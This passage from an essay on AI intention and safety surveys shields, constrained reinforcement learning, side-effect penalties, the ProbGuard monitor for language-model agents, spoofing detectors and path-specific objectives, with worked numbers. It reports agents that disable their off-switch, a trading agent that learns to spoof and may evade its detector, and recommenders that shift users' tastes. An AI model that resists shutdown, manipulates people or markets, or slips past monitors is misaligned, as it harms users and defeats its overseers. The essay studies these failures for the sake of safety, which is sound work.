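In the left-hand column, mixed clips would be the better choice if the user's tastes were going to change anyway. The angry clips are worthwhile because they change his tastes, so the change is a means. In the right-hand column, the angry clips would still be the better choice if the change were guaranteed, because they hold his attention in the first week. The change in his tastes is therefore a side effect.

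The discount factor determines whether changing people's tastes can work as a means. In the left-hand column, the angry clips are worth more only if 4 + 10γ exceeds 6 + 5γ, that is, if γ is above 0.4. A recommender that counts only the present week would show mixed clips. Designers can therefore remove this reason to change people's tastes by lowering the discount factor, without knowing whether their system foresees anything.

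Under Duff's and Ashton's accounts and Ward's subjective definition, the recommender itself intended the change in tastes only if it represented that change in some way. A simple model-free recommender may have no variable for tastes. Ashton and Franklin concede that the causal analysis needs somebody outside the agent, but they find it unsatisfactory to conclude that intent is absent. The analysis does identify why the behaviour led to reward, which is useful to know even if one prefers to call this the system's incentive rather than its intent.

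The table below gives the verdicts for agents that contain no hidden predictions. A large neural network might have learned to predict a user's tastes, in which case the verdicts would be closer to "yes" where changing those tastes is a means to the agent's goal.

| Case and result | Duff's conditions | Quillien and German | Ashton, direct intent | Ward and colleagues, subjective | Ward's behavioural test |
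| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat warms the room | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rat with a habit gets unwanted food | No | No | No, unless the implicit aim counts and it still expects food | No | No, if it also keeps pressing when food is free |
| Pricing program keeps its rival's price high | Only if training counts as belief | No | No | No | Fixed table: no. Still learning: probably |
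| Recommender changes tastes as a means | Only if training counts as belief | No | No | No | Yes, if it adapts when the change is guaranteed |
| Recommender changes tastes as a side effect | No | No | No; oblique only if it estimates the change as almost certain | No | No |

Ashton and Franklin's conclusion holds only if training counts as belief or if the definition of intention doesn't require beliefs. Such a definition would also mean that thermostats have intentions.

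### Measuring intention from outside

An investigator may have to reach a view without knowing what an agent believes. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a method for doing so that needs the agent's policy and a model of its environment. From each state, a program calculates the probability P that the agent will reach the event in question, such as a collision. It also calculates the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve, and combines them into two numbers:

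scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the probability of an event. The intention quotient measures how close the agent came to doing everything possible to bring about that event. Suppose a robot could reach the compactor with a probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and its policy gives 0.7. The scope is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. For a whole run, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent had more influence.

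Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on an icy road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They drew conclusions only when the scope was at least 0.5. They then counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The recorded accident had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to change the outcome.

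The program therefore generated similar scenarios, with a different road surface, a clearer view or a more careful pedestrian, and averaged the results. This separated three cars with different policies:

| Car | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
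| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The investigator's choices affect these results. Cano Córdoba and colleagues sensibly compared the cars only with policies that don't stop when no pedestrian is near, since a car that never moves never hits anyone. But excluding policies changes the quotient. If P is 0.5 and the possible range is 0.1 to 0.9, the quotient is 0.5. If the investigator rules out the most cautious policies and the bottom of the range rises to 0.4, the quotient falls to 0.2, and the same behaviour now looks unintentional. The investigator also chooses the cut-offs, which is still true in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a restatement of the method.

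A high quotient also doesn't distinguish an aim from a side effect. The warehouse robot reliably carries the crate to the compactor because that is the quickest way to clear the aisle, so its quotient for crushing the crate would be close to 1. But if the crate were guaranteed to be crushed anyway, going round would still be worth 3.1 and clearing the aisle would still be worth 4.8, so by the substitution test the robot didn't intend to crush it.

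Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the agent's beliefs and can claim only incomplete evidence. Their method also requires an accurate model of everything relevant to the accident. With such a model, they can show that an agent behaved as an agent trying to cause a crash would. That is a good reason to investigate the agent and its makers, whether or not the agent foresaw the crash.

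### Automatism and Europe's AI Act

In criminal law, automatism is a defence for people who had no awareness of what they were doing. Ashton and Franklin note that it has cleared people who did something in their sleep that would otherwise have been a crime. They consider whether a model-free agent might be in the same position, which could mean that it can't act intentionally.

English courts interpret the defence of automatism narrowly. In Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1992), a lorry driver had killed two people after drifting along the hard shoulder of a motorway. An expert testified that long, monotonous roads can put drivers into a trance-like state in which they still steer but are barely aware of the road ahead. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't automatism, which requires a total destruction of voluntary control. A model-free agent that responds to every change in its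 state looks more like this driver than like a sleepwalker. But losing the defence only means that the driver acted. The prosecution still has to prove intent, or whatever other state of mind the offence requires.

Ashton and Franklin also mention provocation, a partial defence for people who briefly and understandably lose their self-control. It can reduce the seriousness of a killing but doesn't excuse it. They take this as a sign that the law holds people responsible for fast, instinctive actions. It does, but someone who lashes out with a knife in a rage still knows that it can wound or kill. The comparison therefore shows that people can act intentionally without deliberating, but not that they can do so without foreseeing the result.

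Legislators can avoid the problem by prohibiting effects as well as purposes. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act banned systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour in a harmful way. Ashton and Franklin cite this draft as evidence that lawmakers still rely on the purpose of algorithms. Article 5(1)(a) of the Act as adopted in 2024 instead covers techniques used "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, also applies to either the objective or the effect. According to Recital 29, which explains these bans, the provider or deployer need not have intended to cause significant harm.

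For the recommender, a regulator therefore wouldn't have to prove that the change in tastes was a means rather than a side effect. The distortion must still appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The system must also use techniques that are subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". The last of these requires a purpose, but the article doesn't specify whose purpose counts when a system has learned the technique by trial and error.

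## Can harmful actions be blocked when the agent does not foresee them?

A law that covers effects as well as purposes applies to the warehouse robot whether or not the robot had any purpose. Engineers can likewise block harmful effects directly. The robot doesn't have to predict that the compactor will crush a crate if something else predicts it in time.

Despite their doubts about controlling model-free agents, Ashton and Franklin discuss putting a shield between the agent and its environment as one way to do this. They note that a shield often has a world model even when the agent has none.

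### How a shield works

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield from a rule and a rough model of the environment. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way. The agent has to learn by trial and error when to open and close the inlet valve to save energy.

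The engineers first write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", and each step here lasts one second. The tank must never run dry or overflow:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, the rule is:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

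If the valve opens or closes at the next step, it must stay in its new position for the two steps after that.

The engineers then describe how the tank can fill and drain. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. This model contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater.

A program combines the rule and the model into a game with 602 states. On each turn, the environment picks any change the model permits, and the controller then opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if it ever breaks the rule.

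The program finds the states from which the controller can keep the rule forever. It starts with every state that doesn't already break the rule. It then removes each state in which every action could lead to a violation or to a removed state, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. Each remaining state has at least one action that is sure to lead to a remaining state. The shield allows exactly those actions.

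The limits for the tank are easy to check by hand. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second, perhaps with no outflow, so the level could rise by 6 litres. If 99 is the highest safe level, the shield must block opening above 93. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so an open valve must stay open until the level reaches 4. Alshiekh and colleagues give the same two limits. The others in this table follow from the same arithmetic, in whole litres:

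| Valve | Water level | What the shield allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed less than three seconds ago | Any | Keep the setting |
| Closed for longer | 1 | Open |
| Closed for longer | 2 to 93 | Either |
| Closed for longer | 94 to 99 | Stay closed |
| Open for longer | 1 to 3 | Stay open |
| Open for longer | 4 to 97 | Either |
| Open for longer | 98 or 99 | Close |

At level 95 the tank is still safe, and opening the valve would not cause an overflow within the next second. The shield blocks the action anyway, because nothing the controller could do afterwards would be guaranteed to prevent an overflow.

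The same procedure solves the warehouse problem in which a gate closes behind the robot and leaves the compactor as the only place to put the crate. The robot breaks no rule by standing beyond the gate with a crate, but every way out of that state breaks one. The program therefore removes the state, and the shield blocks the robot from driving east.

### Training and deployment

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of allowed actions. If it acts after, it replaces the agent's choice when that choice is unsafe. This second method also works on an agent whose policy is already fixed.

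If the agent is still learning, engineers must decide what reward to record for a blocked action. They can record a penalty, which teaches the agent to avoid the action, though Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe choices. They can instead record the reward earned by the replacement action, but then the agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. Even if the agent has a spotless record with the shield, it could act unsafely without it.

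Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game *Seaquest*. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every test, and often learned faster. The car, which was learning to drive round a block, never crashed with a shield but was still hitting walls at the end of training without one. In *Seaquest*, where the agent commands a submarine, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and didn't change the agent's score. Computing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less each, partly because the models were simple.

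### When the model or the rule is wrong

All the foresight in this method comes from the engineers, who write the rule, supply the model and choose which measurements the shield receives. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second instead of the 2 in the model, the shield still permits opening the valve when the level is 93, and the level can reach 102.

The shield gives even less protection once a measurement has contradicted the model. Alshiekh and colleagues count every state where this has happened as a win for the controller, since they require it to work only in environments that fit the model. Taken literally, their construction then allows every action. It would be better to trigger an emergency stop.

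A shield with a perfect model can still enforce the wrong rule. The tank's shield would let the water get hot enough to scald someone, because the rule covers only the level and the valve.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of their approach, but argue that a model is unavoidable when the set of safe actions depends on the state. This supports Ashton and Franklin's view that controlling such an agent takes a model. But their pessimism is only partly justified, because the model can be outside the agent and much cruder than the one the agent would need to do its job.

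### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that plans for the worst case would hardly let the warehouse robot move, since a person could step out from behind any shelf. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore use a probabilistic model in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of keeping a safety rule for every state and action. One rule they suggest limits the probability of a collision to 0.5%. The shield blocks any action whose probability of staying safe is more than a threshold δ below that of the safest available action.

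Suppose the robot is at a junction and δ is 0.5 percentage points. Assuming it acts as safely as possible afterwards, its chance of avoiding a collision is 99.9% if it waits, 99.6% if it drives north and 97% if it drives east. The shield allows the first two actions and blocks the third. It always allows at least one action, even when every action is dangerous. If a breakdown nearby lowers the figures to 90%, 89.8% and 80%, the shield still allows waiting and driving north.

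These calculations don't use rewards, so the model can leave out everything that matters only to the task. But working out every combination of state and action beforehand can still take a lot of time and memory. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield that does the calculation while the agent runs, looking only a set number of steps ahead, and tests it on a two-player version of Snake.

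Sensors add another kind of uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses noisy sensor readings to adjust the policy's probabilities, making risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them. Suppose a robot's policy drives east with probability 0.8 and north with 0.2, and the sensors give a 70% chance that east is safe and a 100% chance that north is. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of being safe gives 0.56 and 0.2, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.74 and 0.26. The robot will still usually drive east, so this kind of shield is a poor choice where a single accident would be intolerable.

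### Learning the shield's model

Engineers often know what can happen in an environment but not how likely it is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the possible transitions and learns their probabilities while an ordinary Q-learning agent trains. A program counts how often each action leads to each next state. After every 1,000 episodes, it turns the counts into a range for each probability, and a model checker builds a new shield from the ranges.

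When there are few observations, the estimated range for an action's risk is wide. If that range is 10% to 30% and the engineers accept at most 20%, a pessimistic shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Brorholt and colleagues use the pessimistic version by default. It allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

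They repeated each experiment 100 times. In one environment, "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The table shows the final reward and the share of episodes that end in a violation:

| Shield's lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
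| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The unshielded agents received strong penalties for violations but still took the dangerous routes, because the more frequent rewards outweighed the penalties. On the crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead made no difference, presumably because most of the danger lies further along the road. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead removed the risk entirely but reduced the reward by nearly half. In gravity, looking further ahead made the agent somewhat safer each time but also lowered its reward somewhat.

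A longer lookahead barely helped in the other three environments. In a test of collision avoidance between aircraft, 8.3% of episodes were still unsafe with the default shield. The shield's model of the other aircraft, which changes altitude at random, improved slowly, and the shield mostly had to choose among actions that all failed the 95% standard.

The 95% standard also doesn't cap the total risk. The shield from Brorholt and colleagues doesn't count risks the agent has already taken, and it checks only that a safe continuation exists, without making the agent follow it. An action with a 5% immediate risk passes if the agent could avoid all danger afterwards. An agent that takes 20 such actions in a row has a 64% chance of at least one violation.

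Learning the model also requires some unsafe exploration. In 5% of its moves during training, the agent picked at random from all actions, including those the shield would have blocked. When Brorholt and colleagues limited this exploration to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the environments. The shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from one that hasn't been tried often enough, and the obvious way to find out is to try it.

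### A budget for harm

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit on harm into the training itself. The designer defines a cost c alongside the reward r, and a budget d for the expected total cost. The agent has to find the policy π that earns the most reward within the budget:

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

A common way to solve this is to charge the agent a price λ for each unit of cost, and to adjust the price during training. The combined objective is called the Lagrangian:

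L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The agent changes its policy to raise L, while the training program changes λ to lower L. λ therefore rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when the agent stays below it.

In the warehouse, the route past the compactor is worth 4.78 and the longer way round 3.14, so the robot gives up the compactor route once the penalty per crushed crate exceeds the difference, 1.64. In this example, crushed crates are counted without discounting, and the limit is 0.1 per run. The penalty starts at 0 and changes after each round of training by half the difference between the number of crates crushed per run and the limit. If the robot crushes a crate on every run in the first four rounds, the penalty rises by 0.45 each time, to 1.8. The robot then takes the longer route, and the penalty falls by 0.05 per round until it drops below 1.64 and the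 crushing resumes. From then on, each round of crushing raises the penalty enough to produce nine safe rounds.

This is what the designer asked for. The best policy within the budget crushes a crate on one run in ten because that raises its average reward from 3.14 to 3.30. A budget permits harm up to a limit, and an agent that maximises reward will use the whole budget if harm increases its reward.

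To apply the penalty weight λ to single moves, the agent needs an estimate of future cost. It can learn this estimate, the cost value Q_C, by the same rule as its Q-values, except that the cost replaces the reward and the update uses the cost value of the policy's next action instead of a maximum. The robot then picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λ × Q_C(s, a). After enough practice on the compactor route, the cost value of lifting the crate is 1, two moves before the robot sets it down. With λ = 1.8, lifting scores 4.78 − 1.8 = 2.98, which is less than 3.14, so the robot leaves the crate alone.

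A cost value is a general value function whose signal is harm, so the agent can learn it without a world model. In this example, it is the probability that the robot will crush a crate. But it covers only the harm its designer named, and the agent learns it by causing that harm, in a simulator or in the warehouse.

### What an average hides

A limit on expected cost treats very different risks alike. Suppose one policy scuffs the packaging on every delivery, at a cost of 0.1 each time, while another injures someone on one delivery in 1,000, at a cost of 100, and does no damage on the rest. Over 10,000 deliveries, the first scuffs 10,000 packages and the second injures about 10 people, but both have an expected cost of 0.1 per delivery, so the limit allows either both or neither.

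The rare harm is also harder to learn about. In 1,000 practice runs, the second policy has a 37% chance of causing no injury. The measured harm would then be 0, and the training program would lower the penalty for harm when it should leave it unchanged.

Designers can reduce the problem by setting a separate limit on injuries, or by limiting the average cost of the worst 1% of runs. That average is still 0.1 for the first policy, but it is 10 for the second, because a tenth of those runs involve an injury. Designers still need enough data, or a good enough simulator, to find out what the worst runs look like.

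### Keeping other options open

Listing every harm may be no easier than writing a perfect reward. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) try to avoid side effects without listing them. They reason that serious damage usually interferes with many different goals, as when a broken machine can no longer make any of its products. An agent that preserves its ability to reach a variety of other goals may therefore avoid most damage, including kinds its designer never considered.

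Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent learns a Q-value for each of them, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. It then pays a penalty whenever an action changes these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose the warehouse robot is holding the crate and has three auxiliary goals, whose values are 6, 5 and 4 if it does nothing. Setting the crate on ordinary floor changes them to 5.9, 4.9 and 4.1. The absolute changes add up to 0.3, and dividing by the total of 15 gives a penalty of 0.02 before multiplying by λ. Setting the crate on the compactor changes the values to 1, 5 and 0, because two of the goals need an intact crate. Even if nobody has told the robot about compactors, the penalty is 9/15 = 0.6, which is thirty times as large.

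The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be switched off would greatly increase what it can achieve by disabling the switch, so the formula penalises that action, which Turner and colleagues want to prevent.

One experiment compared an ordinary Q-learning agent with a model-free agent that had a penalty based on random auxiliary goals, in five small grid worlds. The ordinary agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. The agent with the penalty avoided the first two but still disabled the switch. Both passed the other two tests, which check that the agent doesn't undo its own good work or interfere with events unrelated to its task. The default was thirty auxiliary goals, but five were enough.

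The failure with the switch comes from a lack of foresight. The agent would be shut down only if it failed to disable the switch within two moves. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a Q-value of 250. Doing nothing for one move has a Q-value of 249, because this value is calculated on the assumption that the agent will disable the switch on the next move. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the difference between running and being shut down is 250.

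Turner and colleagues solved this by giving the agent a perfect world model. The agent simulated an action followed by several steps of doing nothing, and compared the result with doing nothing throughout. It found that one course kept it running while the other ended in shutdown. This version passed all five tests. Attainable utility preservation therefore needs a world model to handle delayed effects, as a shield does.

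### A larger test of side effects

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells but is not penalized for destroying green patterns, which the researchers counted as side effects. Their single auxiliary reward came from a network that had learned to compress the agent's view into one number.

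The comparison is with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, trained on the game's reward alone:

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells, with randomly spawning cells | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

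The method reduced damage in every task, though by very different amounts, and it needed no description of what counts as damage. In the first two tasks and the last, a simple penalty for changing cells from their starting state prevented side effects about as well or better, but the agent usually earned less reward. The penalty failed when cells spawned at random, and the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

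The designer still has to choose the auxiliary goals, what counts as "doing nothing" and the size of the penalty. In the grid worlds, a λ above 1 kept the agent from finishing its task, since finishing ends its ability to do anything else. In SafeLife, a large enough penalty stopped the agent from moving. Turner and colleagues also point out that the agent can make serious mistakes while it is learning, which a shield with a correct model would prevent.

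Some harms do not change the agent's abilities. A robot that reads a customer's medical file aloud in a crowded room can reach all its other goals as easily as before, so it would receive almost no penalty.

### Checking language-model agents as they run

A language model that controls household appliances or runs commands has no simple table of states, but engineers can still track a few facts that matter for safety. *ProbGuard* uses true-or-false statements that experts choose, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is one state, and the program counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 moves from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", a probability of 17%.

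Rare events could be missing from the recordings, so the program adds one imaginary observation for every transition that the experts consider possible. If four transitions are possible from a state with 184 recorded transitions, one that was never recorded gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%, instead of 0.

While the agent runs, a model checker calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. ProbGuard intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold. For example, if the threshold were 0.9 and the predicted probability were 0.86, ProbGuard would add a warning to the agent's instructions, including the rule at risk and the evidence for the prediction. The agent might then turn off the stove before it leaves the kitchen. On a stricter setting, ProbGuard halts the agent.

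In tests on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of an unmonitored agent's level. The strictest halting version reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but completed fewer tasks. Unlike a shield, a warning works only if the language model acts on it.

The researchers also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. ProbGuard raised an alarm before every collision or violation. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, the longest warning came almost 16 seconds ahead. At the loosest setting, one warning came only a hundredth of a second before the car broke a red-light rule. Stricter thresholds gave warnings up to 39 seconds ahead, but they generally also cause more false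 alarms. The researchers had only 30 recorded runs per scenario, far fewer than their mathematical guarantee requires.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists ProbGuard as the only study in its collection that treats safety as a matter of probability. It mentions one other such system from outside the collection, AgentGuard, which learns its model while the agent runs. ProbGuard learns its model beforehand and doesn't update it during monitoring, so its counts describe only the agent that produced the recordings. An operator who replaces GPT-4o-mini with a newer model, or gives the agent new tools, needs to record new runs before relying on the predictions.

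## Can the agent be held to a rule about intent, such as "do not lie"?

A shield can enforce the rule "do not enter this room" using a floor plan and the robot's position, without any information about why the robot is going in.

Suppose the warehouse robot can also send messages, and it tells another robot that a fallen shelf is blocking the north aisle when the aisle is clear. The robot made a mistake if a smudge on its camera looked like a shelf, but it lied if it sent the message to get the aisle to itself. A program that compares messages with the real warehouse would find the same false message in both cases.

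Some laws depend on purpose in the same way. Ashton and Franklin mention competition law, which often prohibits conduct intended to drive other companies out of business. A low price may be legal if a company charges it to attract customers but illegal if the aim is to drive out competitors. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models two financial trading strategies, spoofing and "pinging", that are both based on manipulating the market but have different legal standing.

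American law counts an order as spoofing only if the trader meant from the start to cancel it. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, notes that recklessness is not enough under the regulator's guidance. He infers that a trading program that learns to spoof by itself might not break the rule, although it would harm other traders just as much.

### What a reward can express

Ashton and Franklin take their account of deception from the philosopher Markus Kneer. In the ordinary concept, an agent deceives someone if:

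- it represents something false as a fact,
- it knows that the representation is false, and
- it intends the other person to believe it.

A reward can express the first element when somebody can check the facts. A simulator records which aisles are clear, so the designer can subtract points for every false message. This should discourage lies, but it also penalises honest mistakes. Suppose the robot's camera is wrong 10% of the time when it shows a blocked aisle, and a correct warning earns 1. If a false warning loses 5, a warning is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. If it loses 10, a warning is worth −0.1, and the robot learns not to report blocked aisles. The penalty also misses statements that are true but misleading, such as "a shelf fell in the north aisle this morning" when somebody has since cleared it away.

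The reward can express the second element only if it depends on what the agent believes. If the camera is the robot's only source of information, the designer can penalise messages that contradict what the camera shows, instead of false messages. But a large network combines many sources, and nobody can simply look up what it believes.

The third element is the hardest because a reward that depends only on the state and the action is the same whatever the action was for. Whether the robot meant its message to be believed depends on what it would have done if the other robot were going to stay away anyway, which can't be determined from a single move. But designers can change what the agent gains from being believed. For example, a robot that doesn't benefit from an empty aisle has no reason to lie to get one.

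Some definitions of deception don't mention knowledge. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same main title draws on studies of animal signals and requires that the false beliefs secure an outcome that benefits the system. An observer can apply either definition without knowing the agent's mental state, but both still depend on the purpose the false belief serves.

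### A trading agent and a spoofing detector

Byrd trains a program to recognise the forbidden behaviour and lets that program influence the agent. The agent trades in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders, ten of which are high-frequency traders that predict prices from the list of open orders.

He first wrote a spoofer by hand. It buys shares, then places extra bids slightly below the best current bid. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and bid higher. The spoofer sells its shares at the raised price and cancels the extra bids before anyone can accept them.

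Each of these actions is ordinary, so the detector has to look at the sequence. Buying, placing three bids, selling and then cancelling the three bids looks like spoofing, but the same eight actions arranged differently may not. Byrd cut the simulated traders' records into about 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, 3.2% of them from the spoofer, and trained a neural network to identify the spoofer's. For each action, the network used only whether it placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or to sell. In a test on about 520,000 sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

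Byrd knew the spoofer's purpose because he had programmed it, and he labelled its sequences accordingly. The detector learned which patterns go with that label, but it doesn't determine what any trader intends.

Byrd next put a Q-learning agent into the market and rewarded it only for profit, less a small fee for each request to the exchange. It learned to spoof without any encouragement. He then tried two ways of using the detector's output, Θ, which runs from 0 for normal trading to 1 for spoofing. The first reduces the reward for a profitable sale:

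new reward = old reward × (1 − Θ)

If the detector's output is 0.9, a profit of $1,000 counts as only $100. The second method leaves the reward unchanged and changes how the agent picks its actions. The agent normally chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^Q, so actions with higher Q-values are more likely. Byrd replaced Q with Q × (1 − Θ), where Θ is what the detector would output if the agent took that action next. If a suspicious action has a Q-value of 2 and an innocent one has a Q-value of 1, the agent would normally choose the suspicious action 73% of the time. With detector outputs of 0.9 for the suspicious action and 0 for the innocent one, that falls to 31%.

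When Q-values are negative, this formula can make the suspicious action more likely. If that action has a Q-value of −2 and the alternative has −1, the same detector outputs raise the suspicious action's probability from 27% to 69%, because multiplying −2 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2. Spoofing was profitable in Byrd's market, so the problem may rarely have come up there.

For comparison, Byrd also trained an agent that could only buy at the current price, sell or wait, and therefore couldn't spoof. The last column gives the average result of the high-frequency traders, leaving out the one closest to the exchange:

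| Agent | Average detector output | Agent's daily profit | Daily result of each high-frequency trader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unable to spoof | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Free to spoof | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Detector changes the choice of actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |
| Detector reduces rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |

The two agents with a detector earned about a third as much as the spoofing agent in the table. The difference depends on the size of the spoofing agent's orders, because its average profit ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000 as that size varied. The agents with a detector also avoided the catastrophic losses that the spoofing agent occasionally made, probably when somebody accepted one of its fake bids.

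It is less certain that these agents stopped manipulating the market. They earned about 50 times as much as the agent that couldn't spoof, and the high-frequency traders lost nearly 50 times as much to the market. Byrd attributes this to the agents having more kinds of order to work with. They may also have found a milder manipulation that the detector missed. The detector can't rule this out, because Byrd equates spoofing with a high detector output. A better test would be to hide the agent's bids from the other traders and see whether placing them is still profitable.

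Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only inhibit behaviour that it detects. He recommends using several detectors together and giving high priority to their robustness. He also cites work in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise its orders as the normal activity of a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell.

### Removing the reason to influence something

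A designer does not have to recognise manipulation if they can ensure that the agent gains nothing from it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start by identifying "delicate state", a part of the environment that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Their examples include people's political beliefs and the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid a trader to influence deliberately.

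The training program then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. Suppose a trader buys 100 shares at $100, places fake bids that push the price to $101, and sells. Ordinary training counts a profit of $100. If the price would have stayed at $100 without the bids, a path-specific objective counts a profit of $0, less the fees. If the price was going to rise to $101 anyway, the trader gets credit for the full $100. The trader can still learn to predict the market, but it earns no reward for moving the price.

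Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the method, the training program calculates every reward as though the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round.

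This agent still responds to the person's position. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. In one version, the agent made a random move 10% of the time and sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, it took the short path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases.

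The path-specific objective is closely connected to the substitution test for intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome, in their sense, only where a causal diagram has a path from the agent's decision through that outcome to its reward. The path-specific objective removes exactly these paths. Ashton and Franklin are right that we can't ask a model-free agent not to intend something, but a designer who knows the causal structure can train the agent so that it has no reason to form the intention.

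The designer has to supply that knowledge by choosing the delicate variable and estimating how it would have developed by default. In a simulator, the designer can run the default behaviour and observe the result. In a real market, nobody can observe what the price would have been without the trader's bids. Farquhar and colleagues say that experiments alone can't identify these effects when they extend over more than one step. They suggest approximations, such as holding the delicate variable at its starting value.

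Harmful side effects can also remain. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. They treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build up users' loyalty. The method slowed the change in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

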